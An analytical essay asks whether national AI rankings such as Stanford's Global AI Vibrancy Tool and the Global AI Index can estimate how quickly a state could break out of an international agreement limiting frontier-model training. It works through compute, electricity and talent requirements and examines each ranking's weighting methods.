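# National AI power rankings as guides to breakout capacity

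## Breakout capacity and what a national AI ranking measures

National AI rankings order countries by their scores on artificial intelligence. The best known are the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media started and The Observer now publishes, and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Each is a composite index built from dozens of indicators, such as the number of AI journal articles from a country or the private money its AI firms raise. The index rescales these indicators to make them comparable, weights them and adds them into a single score.

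A small literature has developed on how states might agree to limit the training of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their date. Anyone negotiating such an agreement has to judge how quickly each party could undo it. That depends largely on how many AI chips a state could obtain and who there knows how to use them, and much of this information is secret or uncertain. The rankings are public and cover many countries, so a negotiator might take a high rank as a sign that a country could advance quickly if it left the agreement. Whether the ranks support that inference depends on what leaving would involve.

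### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need, after deciding to leave or break an agreement, to finish training a model the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it commonly means the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2020). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI, where it means the time from a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until it succeeds.

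Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, apply the concept of breakout capacity in a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) and require parties to move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. A governing council could also cap yearly chip production so that no party can build up the means to break out quickly. Under a harsher treaty that scrapped the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the team prefers monitoring because the chips have good uses and inspectors can probably keep track of them.

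The narrower definition above uses a treaty threshold as the endpoint because the threshold is a number, whereas nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take. Breakout capacity therefore means the chips, electricity, people and know-how a state could put into the forbidden training run. More capacity means a shorter breakout time.

Nuclear breakout times have two limitations that also apply to AI. During the talks on the 2015 Iran deal, negotiators used breakout time as a yardstick for the restrictions they wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the resulting one-year figure covered only Iran's declared facilities and left out any covert programme. Breakout time also does not measure intent. By mid-2020 Iran's had fallen to between three and six months, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign of a decision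 to build a bomb. A country with a short AI breakout time may likewise have no wish to break out.

### What a training run needs

Training a frontier model takes at least thousands of specialised chips joined by fast links. With 2025 methods, training required far more traffic between chips than inference, which is running a finished model. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest slow cables as one way to let a country run its existing models but not train new ones. A national chip count overstates capacity if the chips are scattered across many server rooms, though perhaps by less than it used to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are having growing success with training spread over many smaller clusters.

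Spreading chips out also makes them harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia processor commonly used as a unit for counting AI chips), but that those with fewer than a hundred may be quite difficult to find. Verification becomes more promising once inspectors know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates classifying what chips are doing, from evidence such as their power draw and communication with one another, as highly feasible within two years.

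Electricity is the next requirement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. Using that much energy over 145 days requires a steady draw of about 90 megawatts, while using it in two weeks requires roughly 900. A state that wants to train such a model ten times faster therefore needs ten times the grid capacity as well as ten times the chips.

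Breakout capacity also depends on people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their treaty would restrict, and those who have taken a very large run from start to finish must be fewer still. They bring software that keeps thousands of chips synchronized and recovers when some fail. They also know how to gather and clean the training data, and which experiments to run first. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas regards such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A country with money can buy chips faster than it can acquire this experience, unless experienced people are willing to move there.

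### A simple estimate

The simplest estimate of breakout time has two terms:

time = preparation + C / (n × p × u)

C is the amount of computation in the training run, in FLOP; n is the number of chips; p is the speed of one chip, in FLOP per second; and u is the share of that speed the operators achieve. The second term is the size of the job divided by the rate of work.

A reasonable choice for C is 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. If p is about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and u is 0.4, then 100,000 chips do 4×10^19 operations a second and finish the run in about 145 days. The same run takes about four years with 10,000 chips and about two weeks with a million.

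The Grok 4 figure was already Epoch AI's largest in September 2025. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. Estimates for somewhat older closed models are also uncertain; Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 FLOP, as speculative. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a leading run one year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, however, because the large companies have been putting a lot of their computing into experiments and more efficient methods.

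The table applies the same p and u to three sizes of run and leaves out preparation.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP (the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues) | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2.5×10^27 FLOP (five times Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

Breakout time evidently depends as much on the agreement's compute limit as on the state. If the limit were as low as 10^24 FLOP, any country with one large data centre could exceed it within days of starting a training run, and almost all of its breakout time would be preparation. If the limit were near the compute used to train Grok 4, the run would take weeks or years, depending on how many chips the country had.

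Preparation is the harder term to estimate. A state whose companies already run big clusters has to take the chips off other work and settle on a training recipe. A state that has chips but nowhere to put them has to build data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country outside an agreement in this second position, and asks how much notice members should have to give before withdrawing if they are to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale should take 12, so Finke recommends four months' notice. A state without chips has to buy, smuggle or manufacture them, and the formula is of little help in estimating how long that takes.

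The other inputs are also debatable. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and half the rated speed, so their 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Under those assumptions, each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work as in the example above, which cuts the 145 days to 58. A real site gives a rough check on the order of magnitude. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If GPT-4 took around 2×10^25 FLOP, that is enough compute to train nearly one Grok 4 a month.

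C is also a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Better methods also reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years of that trend, the 145-day run would take 16 days on the same chips, provided the state breaking out knew the newer methods. For this reason, their draft restricts research as well as training.

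Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies with an agreement, so any estimate of it should be dated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which both stop advancing their models but keep doubling their computing power every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need 5.74. The formula above would give a much steeper fall, since sixteen times the chips finish a fixed run sixteen times sooner. But Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, and that some of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, which extra chips don't speed up. In another case, where the follower has the leader's computing power from the outset, it needs 4.4 months instead of 12. These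 numbers come from scenarios and aren't estimates for any real country, but the direction seems right. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar criticism of Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China. Under that plan, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and all of it would be available if the deal collapsed.

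### Starting from an open-weight model

A state need not start from nothing, although the formula so far assumes that it does. It can continue training an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which compares models on its own index of capability. The average gap on that index is eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Public tests may somewhat overstate the open models' capability, so the true lag could be longer.

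Iran's enriched uranium was a head start of the same kind. According to the Arms Control Association, bringing uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of bringing it to weapons grade. Inspectors can count and remove uranium, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and may undermine controls that rely on hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues accepts this. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Since many of these are already public, the draft lets people use them and forbids only further training above 10^23 FLOP. A state could reach that threshold easily, since a thousand chips would take about three days at the speeds in the example.

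How much time a downloaded model saves a state depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids large modifications of existing models, the download removes most of the work. If it forbids only models beyond the present frontier, the state still has to complete a large training run, though a good model will help. In either case, anyone with an internet connection can download the model, so it shortens breakout time for many states at once and does little to distinguish between them. They still differ mostly in chips, electricity and people.

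### Vibrancy, readiness and power

The rankings measure things other than breakout capacity, as most of their names indicate. Vibrancy is the amount of AI research, investment, hiring and public discussion in a country. Stanford's tool gives weight to education and public opinion as well as infrastructure. Readiness is the ability to adopt AI, which may depend on sound digital services, a competent civil service and suitable laws. A small, well-run state can be well prepared to use AI that other countries train.

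Power, in the sense of influence over what others can do, is closer to breakout capacity but still differs from it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, as Scher and colleagues note. Each company gives its home country leverage over every frontier developer. But lithography machines and chip factories cannot train models, and most of the finished processors go into data centres elsewhere. A country might turn this leverage into chips of its own over several years, but a breakout measured in months depends on the chips it can already run.

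A score for AI vibrancy, readiness or power can't show how long a country would need to train a forbidden model, because a score of 60 out of 100 has no unit and can't be converted into months. A ranking might still put countries in roughly the right order, or separate the few that could train such a model within a year from the many that could not. That possibility is worth testing, and scholars of nuclear proliferation made a similar assumption when they built composite indices of nuclear capability. Rich countries with many researchers do tend to have more data centres, but the countries that don't fit this pattern would cause problems for a negotiator relying on a ranking.

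## How the Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool weights countries

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool is an interactive website from the AI Index, a project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that compiles statistics on AI. The tool dates from 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024). ADR Association's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes an earlier version with up to 29 countries and 23 indicators. The team relaunched the tool in November 2024 with 36 countries and 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars.

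*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explains how the relaunched tool works and gives its formulas and all its weights, so anyone can calculate how much a single indicator contributes to a country's score.

### Which countries and figures the tool includes

The team wanted indicators that were relevant to AI, accurate and updated every year. It also gave priority to those with data for the most countries and years, which ruled out some it would have liked to use. For example, surveys of how many businesses use AI covered too few countries, and opinion surveys changed their questions from year to year. Data on each country's stock of AI chips would have had trouble meeting the same criteria, since much of it is secret.

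To be included, a country normally needed data on at least 70 percent of the indicators, averaged over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fell short, but the team kept them for their strategic importance and advises caution with their results. In 2023 the team had data on only 55 percent of the indicators for Russia and 57 percent for Saudi Arabia, compared with 98 percent for the United States. The tool fills such gaps with the median value across all countries.

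The tool does not score states outside the 36. These include Iran, North Korea and Taiwan, despite Taiwan's place in chip manufacturing. A negotiator worried that a country outside an agreement might train a forbidden model could easily find that the tool does not cover that country.

### From raw figures to one score

The calculation has three steps. The first is min-max normalisation, which puts every indicator on the same scale:

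x = 100 × (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here r is a country's raw figure, and "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes among the 36 countries. The leading country on an indicator therefore gets 100 and the last gets 0. In the second step, the tool takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar:

p = Σ(w × x) / Σw

The symbol Σ means "add up", w is the weight of an indicator, from 0 to 10, and p is the country's score on that pillar. The third step averages the pillars in the same way:

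V = Σ(W × p) / ΣW

W is the weight of a pillar, also from 0 to 10, and V is the final vibrancy score. A country would score 100 only if it led on every indicator with a nonzero weight.

In 2023, for example, the United States produced 61 notable machine learning models, a category that Epoch AI maintains, and China produced 15. If at least one of the 36 countries produced none, the United States gets 100 on this indicator and China about 25. The indicator has 9 of the 70 weighting points in its pillar, and the pillar has 10 of the 35 points across all pillars. The models therefore add 3.67 points to the United States' final score and about 0.90 to China's.

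### Who set the weights

Fattorini and colleagues say that the weights come from an expert panel of four senior members of the AI Index team. Each member weighted every pillar and indicator by how relevant it seemed, and the tool uses the median of the four weights. The paper notes that statistical methods can also derive weights from how the indicators vary together, but that the results may be harder to interpret.

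| Pillar | Indicators | Weight (0–10) | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | 10 | 28.57% |
| Economy | 10 | 8 | 22.86% |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 6 | 17.14% |
| Policy and governance | 3 | 4 | 11.43% |
| Responsible AI | 6 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Education | 2 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Public opinion | 3 | 2 | 5.71% |
| Diversity | 1 | 1 | 2.86% |

These weights reflect data quality as well as the subject's importance. The panel considered education and responsible AI relatively important, for instance, but gave each a weight of only 2 because the data were limited. The education figures count degree programmes taught in English, which puts many countries at a disadvantage. Three indicators got a weight of zero because they covered fewer than 40 percent of countries, so only 39 of the 42 affect the score.

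The panel also lowered the weight of infrastructure, the pillar that matters most for breakout capacity. The paper calls infrastructure critical but explains that its weight of 6 reflects missing measures, such as the availability of data centres. This is defensible in a general index, since a pillar with poor data can mislead. But it makes the tool worse for estimating breakout capacity, because the tool already lacks figures on data centres and then gives less weight to the infrastructure figures it does have.

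### Effective weights

An indicator's effective weight is its share of the final score. It equals the indicator's share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Supercomputer performance, for example, makes up 27.03 percent of the infrastructure pillar, which makes up 17.14 percent of the score, so its effective weight is 4.63 percent. The table gives the same calculation for selected indicators.

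| Indicator | Share of pillar × pillar's share of score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Journal and conference papers and their citations (four indicators) | 41.43% × 28.57% | 11.84% |
| Supercomputer performance | 27.03% × 17.14% | 4.63% |
| Semiconductor exports | 27.03% × 17.14% | 4.63% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 38.46% × 11.43% | 4.40% |
| AI laws passed | 38.46% × 11.43% | 4.40% |
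| Number of supercomputers | 24.32% × 17.14% | 4.17% |
| Internet speed | 21.62% × 17.14% | 3.71% |
| Notable machine learning models | 12.86% × 28.57% | 3.67% |
| Private investment in AI | 15.87% × 22.86% | 3.63% |
| AI patents granted | 11.43% × 28.57% | 3.27% |
| Gender balance among AI workers | 100% × 2.86% | 2.86% |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 39.13% × 5.71% | 2.24% |

A strategy document counts almost as much as supercomputer performance. The strategy indicator records only whether a country has one, so publishing a strategy earns the full 4.40 points as long as some other country has none. A country that went from no private AI investment to the American level, $67 billion in 2023, would gain only 3.63 points.

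The tool's two supercomputer indicators come closest to counting chips, and together they have an effective weight of 8.80 percent. Papers and citations together have a third more weight than that. None of the tool's four infrastructure indicators is specific to AI, although Fattorini and colleagues criticise other national trackers for including broad measures that aren't, such as the share of people who use the internet. No indicator in any pillar measures electricity supply.

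The published ranking for 2023 uses slightly different weights because semiconductor export figures were missing for every country, and in that case the tool drops the indicator and shares its weight among the others. If the weight stays within the pillar, as the second formula implies, supercomputer performance rises to 6.35 percent, the number of supercomputers to 5.71 percent and internet speed to 5.08 percent. The strategy document then counts for about 70 percent as much as supercomputer performance, which is less than under the default weights but still generous.

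### What the weights did to the 2023 scores

The United States ranked first for 2023 with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21, India with 25.54 and the United Arab Emirates with 22.72. France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Singapore completed the top ten, with Singapore scoring 18.15.

The effective weights help explain some of these results. The United Kingdom had the most AI study programmes and the most mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings. Each first place was worth 2.64 points, so together they supplied about a fifth of the British score. That is more than the gap between the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, two places below it. China published the most AI journal and conference papers, which earned it 5.71 points before any credit for citations. Its notable models, as calculated above, earned it less than one point. Papers may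 well be a fair sign of an active research community, but a country that left an agreement would need to train a model, and the tool gives far more credit for leading in papers than for coming a distant second in notable models.

In the standard version of the ranking, about a fifth of the weight goes to rates, medians and ratios that do not grow with a country, so size matters less than one might expect. These measures include internet speed, the share of workers with AI skills, and how fast AI hiring is growing relative to other hiring. The effect is clearest in the Economic Competitiveness Index, one of three sub-indices the team builds from parts of the main index. Luxembourg scored 26.25 on it in 2023, just behind China's 27.09. Fattorini and colleagues attribute this to Luxembourg's top-three places on AI hiring, talent concentration and the net migration of AI workers. A training run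 depends on a country's total resources, so these measures add little for judging breakout capacity.

The tool also has a view that adjusts the indicators for population. Luxembourg ranks first in this view with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. This may help a small country compare its policies with those of its peers, but it would be a poor guide to which countries could assemble 100,000 chips.

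Another sub-index, the Innovation Index, comes closer to what a negotiator needs because it uses only the research and infrastructure pillars. With the standard pillar weights, supercomputers would make up about 19 percent of it, or about 26 percent in a year without export figures. Papers and citations would also make up about 26 percent, so academic publishing counts for at least as much as computing hardware. In 2023 the United States scored 79.20 on this sub-index and China 53.08. India was third, Japan fourth with 16.96, and Spain tenth with 11.18. The remaining sub-index, on policy, covers laws, strategies and public discussion. Belgium scored 55.92 on it, not far behind the United States at 63.14.

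### The 2025 edition

Stanford published a new edition of the tool on 24 November 2025. It extends the data through 2024 and streamlines the set of indicators, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025). Its seven pillars are research and development, responsible AI, economy, talent, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure (Daily Excelsior, *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool*, 2025). Some press coverage, including Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, still uses the 2024 edition's description of 42 indicators in eight areas.

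Talent is the new pillar, and education and diversity no longer have their own pillars. Talent seems to combine some of the old education and economy indicators. Daily Excelsior says it draws on AI education programmes, while The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) lists AI skills and AI hiring under talent. India ranks second on talent, behind Singapore, according to Business Standard's *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China* (2026).

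Because of these changes, the effective weights above apply only to the 2024 edition. Removing an indicator raises the share of every other indicator in its pillar, and moving the hiring figures out of the economy pillar would give investment a larger share of that pillar. The overall method of scoring and combining pillars is the same, as are the leaders. The table compares the new top five's scores in both editions and adds their strongest pillars in the newer one, as Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) reports them.

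| Country | 2024 edition (2023 data) | 2025 edition (2024 data) | Strongest pillars, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 | 78.60 | Economy, infrastructure |
| China | 40.17 | 36.95 | Research and development |
| India | 25.54 | 21.59 | Talent |
| South Korea | 20.48 | 17.24 | Infrastructure, public opinion |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 | 16.64 | Talent, infrastructure |

The two columns of scores do not show a reliable trend because the indicators changed between editions. The American lead over China appears to grow from about 30 points to about 42, but this may partly reflect the new indicators. The United Kingdom appears to fall from third in the 2024 edition to fifth in the 2025 edition. However, the newer edition also revised the ranking for 2023, and Daily Excelsior reports that the United Kingdom rose one place from sixth in that revised ranking. The loss of a separate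 education pillar, where the United Kingdom had done well, may partly explain its lower placement in the newer edition.

South Korea's fourth place is also an uncertain guide to breakout capacity, partly because public opinion is one of its two strongest pillars. In the 2024 edition, that pillar consisted entirely of social media measures: how much people posted about AI, the country's share of the worldwide discussion, and whether the posts were positive. Such enthusiasm might help AI products spread, but it would do little to speed up the training of AI models.

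Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Canada rank sixth to tenth. France is 13th, one place below Luxembourg, and Germany is 15th. Russia is 28th, between Italy and Austria. Its low position is hard to interpret because much of its data was missing in the previous edition.

There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. In July 2026, Infobae still presented the ranking with 2024 data as the latest. The Free Press Journal refers to a 2026 index, but India's third place in it matches the 2025 edition, so it is probably the same ranking under a newer date. Anyone who consults the tool in late 2026 therefore sees data from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year over the long run. If that rate has continued, such runs have become about 25 times larger in two years.

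Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) provides some of the information that the 2024 tool lacked, including a world map of data-centre counts. The report is a separate annual publication, and none of its nine chapters is a vibrancy ranking. Infobae cites its figure of 5,427 data centres for the United States, more than ten times as many as any other country. Data-centre counts are still a rough proxy for chip counts, but a closer one than internet speed.

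### What the authors say the tool is for

Fattorini and colleagues intend the tool for fairly modest uses. They want to help policymakers find policies that work, decide what research to fund and understand the geopolitical effects of AI. They expect business leaders to look for emerging centres of AI activity, and members of the public to see how their own country compares with others. On the tool's web page, Stanford HAI adds that the tool identifies national indicators that can guide policy decisions. A minister who wants to know why a neighbouring country attracts more AI workers could learn something from the migration and hiring figures, regardless of the countries' overall ranks.

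Stanford's publicity makes slightly bolder claims. Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, the press release for the 2024 launch, refers to measuring the strength of AI ecosystems, and the accompanying article has "power rankings" in its headline. In that article, project manager Nestor Maslej says the team wanted stories about which countries lead in AI to be grounded "in fact". This is a claim about where countries stand now. The methodology paper says that better data centres give a country an advantage in large experiments, but it does not claim that the score shows how large an experiment a country could run, or how soon.

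Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks depend heavily on the weights, which users can change if they disagree with them. One unusual year can also move a country up or down, so the team plans to add averages over three or five years. Only about nine points separated third place from tenth in 2023, so slight changes in the weights can reorder the countries in between. The team therefore advises readers to treat ranks below the top few more flexibly. A negotiator probably already knows that the United States and China come first, and would most want help with the countries below them, where the ranking is least reliable.

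## How the Global AI Index and the readiness indices score countries

The publisher of the Global AI Index describes it as a measure of national AI capacity, a broader term than breakout capacity, though it sounds closer to it than Stanford's "vibrancy" does. Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance* defines capacity as the ability to create and maintain AI systems now and in the future, and says that wider adoption of AI adds to it. A country could therefore raise its score by using models that others have trained.

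### Pillars and editions

*The Global AI Index*, by Cesareo and White, describes the index's three pillars and their seven sub-pillars. Implementation covers talent (the supply of skilled AI workers), infrastructure (from electricity and internet access to supercomputers) and operating environment (regulation and public opinion). Innovation covers research (including publications and citations) and development (the platforms and algorithms that AI projects rely on). Investment covers government strategy and commercial activity, such as startups.

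Tortoise Media released the first edition of the Global AI Index in December 2019, covering 54 countries. In Zicari's *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (2020), the index's director says that the United States scored almost twice as high as China, and that experts expected China to overtake the United States in five to ten years. In the 2024 edition, the United States scored 100 points and China 54, so the ratio had barely changed.

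| Edition | Countries | Indicators | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (June 2023) | 62 | 111 | United States, China, Singapore, United Kingdom, Canada |
| Fifth (September 2024) | 83 | 122 | United States, China, Singapore, United Kingdom, France |
| Sixth (2025) | 93 | 108 | United States, China, Singapore, United Kingdom, South Korea |

The sixth edition draws on 24 public and private sources, according to Taiwan News, but African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* gives the number as 23. No seventh edition seems to have appeared yet.

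The first four places have been stable since 2023, but countries below them can move many places in a year. The United Arab Emirates rose from a shared 19th place in 2024 to tenth in the sixth edition, while India fell from tenth to 17th. Some of this movement probably reflects real events, such as Gulf spending on AI. But the publisher also changed the set of indicators between the two editions, and the ranks alone don't show how much of the movement came from each cause.

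The scores are even harder to compare across editions. ictt.by's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language summary of the 2024 report, shows Singapore losing 17.7 points in a year while keeping third place. Russia's infrastructure score fell from 64.1 to 20. Its actual infrastructure surely did not shrink by two-thirds in that time, so most of the drop must come from changes in the indicators, the countries included or the method.

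### Weights and missing data

The overall score is a weighted sum of the sub-pillar scores, much as in Stanford's tool. The publisher's methodology report for 2023 gives the weight of each sub-pillar. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) use these weights in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* to test how stable the ranking is. The table sets the 2023 weights beside the 2024 scores of two countries, as ictt.by reports them.

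| Sub-pillar | Weight (2023) | Singapore (2024) | United Kingdom (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 26% | 25 | 23 |
| Commercial ventures | 24% | 27 | 25 |
| Talent | 15% | 20 | 32 |
| Development | 14% | 21 | 12 |
| Infrastructure | 11% | 50 | 27 |
| Operating environment | 6% | 55 | 90 |
| Government strategy | 4% | 59 | 65 |
| **Weighted sum** | 100% | 30.1 | 29.4 |
| **Published score** | | 32 | 30 |

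Research and commercial ventures make up half of the Global AI Index score. Infrastructure makes up 11 percent, even less than the 17 percent it has in Stanford's tool. But the index also gives policy documents less weight, with only 4 percent for everything under government strategy. Unlike Stanford's tool, it covers electricity. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* lists electricity and computing power among the physical foundations that the sixth edition covers. However, Cesareo and White refer to the reliability and scale of "access infrastructure", which suggests that the electricity figures reflect whether homes and businesses have dependable power more than whether the grid could supply another large data centre.

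The publisher estimates missing data and gives less weight to indicators with many gaps. As with Stanford's weights, this suits a general index better than an estimate of breakout capacity. Chip stocks are often secret, so a chip indicator, if the publisher added one, would probably get a low weight. The age of the data may matter too. Upadhyay notes that the 2023 edition used the latest available figures but accepted some from as early as 2016, before any of the chips that now train frontier models existed.

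Checking a score requires more than the seven sub-pillar weights. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes two further levels of aggregation, in which indicators combine into categories and a weighted sum of the categories gives each sub-pillar score. Without the weights at those levels, readers cannot calculate the effective weight of supercomputers, although they can for Stanford's tool. The 2023 weights show only that supercomputers, electricity and internet access together had 11 percent. Puerta Pereira also criticises the index for including many indicators that are not specific to AI and for not letting users change the weights.

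Sub-pillar weights for the later editions do not seem to be readily available. Applying the 2023 weights to the nine highest-ranked countries in 2024, and rescaling so that the United States gets 100, gives each country a score within two points of its published one, so the publisher probably changed the weights little, if at all. But a government that wanted to dispute its rank would need the exact weights, because only four points separated fifth place from tenth in 2024 and a two-point difference could move a country several places.

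### How much the weights matter

Even a tiny change in the weights can reorder countries that rank next to each other. Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure in the 2023 edition from 11 to 12 percent and lowered that of the operating environment from 6 to 5 percent. Canada and South Korea, which had ranked fifth and sixth, swapped places.

The team then simulated the ranking many times with random weights and built a new ranking from how often each country outranked each of the others. The United States and China still came first and second, but the United Kingdom dropped from fourth to seventh, behind South Korea, Germany and Canada. When the simulations kept the publisher's order of importance, with research always weighted most and government strategy least, the top four kept their places and the countries below them changed places. As with Stanford's tool, the ranking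 is most dependable for the top countries, where a negotiator needs it least.

Campello and colleagues also found that several sub-pillars overlap heavily. Research scores have a correlation of 0.86 with scores for commercial ventures and 0.85 with scores for development, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. The index therefore counts some of the same strengths several times, and it gives the most weight to research, which overlaps most with the other sub-pillars. Infrastructure scores are less closely correlated with the rest, at 0.62 with research, 0.52 with commercial ventures and 0.36 with talent. So a country's good score for talent or commercial ventures is only a loose guide to its infrastructure, and an even looser one to its chips.

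### Scale and intensity

The index combines measures of scale and intensity. Scale is a country's total AI capacity, and intensity is that capacity relative to its population or the size of its economy, according to SecurityInformed's notice of the 2024 launch. For example, the number of AI scientists in a country is a measure of scale, while the number per million people is a measure of intensity.

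Per-capita and total measures can rank countries in opposite orders. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) gives an example from manufacturing. China has only 166 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 818 in Singapore and 449 in Germany. But China has about two million robots in total, and in 2024 it installed more than the rest of the world combined. Estimating how many cars a country's robots could build requires the total.

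A spending figure that Upadhyay cites in Singapore's favour has the same problem. Relative to GDP, Singapore spends 18 times as much on AI research as the United States. But the American economy is roughly 55 times as large, so by this measure the United States still spends about three times as much in total.

The publisher reports separate scores for scale and intensity, which can be used to estimate how much each contributes to the overall score. Weighting scale about five times as heavily as intensity, then rescaling so that the United States gets 100, gives results within about 1.5 points of the published overall score for each of the top nine countries in 2024. This weighting is inferred from the published figures and is not a documented rule.

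| Country | Scale | Intensity | Published score | Score from a 5:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 57 | 33 | 54 | 55.5 |
| Singapore | 16 | 100 | 32 | 31.4 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 49 | 30 | 29.5 |
| France | 23 | 47 | 28 | 28.3 |
| South Korea | 22 | 46 | 27 | 27.2 |
| Germany | 23 | 39 | 27 | 26.9 |
| Canada | 20 | 49 | 26 | 26.0 |
| Israel | 14 | 74 | 26 | 25.1 |

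Singapore's third place depends on its perfect score for intensity, which supplies more than half of its points under this mix. On scale alone, it would be eighth at best. With its own scale but the United Kingdom's intensity of 49, Singapore would score about 22.5 and rank tenth, just behind India, which has 24 points in *The world's AI superpowers, ranked*. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* also cites intensity, along with strategic investments, in explaining Singapore's third place in the sixth edition.

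Looking only at the sub-pillars doesn't remove this effect. The weighted sum of Singapore's sub-pillar scores was about 30, nearly twice its scale score of 16, so at least some of the sub-pillars must already contain figures relative to population or GDP. Infrastructure may be one of these. Singapore's score of 50 is half the American score and well above Germany's 32, but it doesn't show that Singapore has half as much computing power as the United States. Singapore's lead over the United Kingdom on infrastructure also affects the final order, because it is worth about 2.5 points and their published scores are only two points apart. The relative figures also explain why Singapore usually stayed third when Campello and colleagues varied the weights, since changing the balance between sub-pillars left those figures inside them.

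### Why a breakout estimate needs totals

The formula for breakout time contains the total number of chips but not the population.

An imaginary state with six million people and 60,000 chips would score higher on intensity than one with 300 million people and 1.5 million chips, because it has twice as many chips per person. At the chip speeds in the earlier example, though, the small state would need about eight months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and the large state would need ten days. The same holds for skilled people, because a large training run needs a team of a certain size, whatever its share of the workforce.

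Luxembourg is an even clearer case. It comes first in Stanford's per-capita view, but in the 2024 Global AI Index it shared 19th place with the United Arab Emirates at 17 points, according to *The world's AI superpowers, ranked*. Luxembourg's capacity did not change between the two rankings. They differ mainly in how they adjust for a country's size, and the Global AI Index seems to weight scale much more heavily than intensity.

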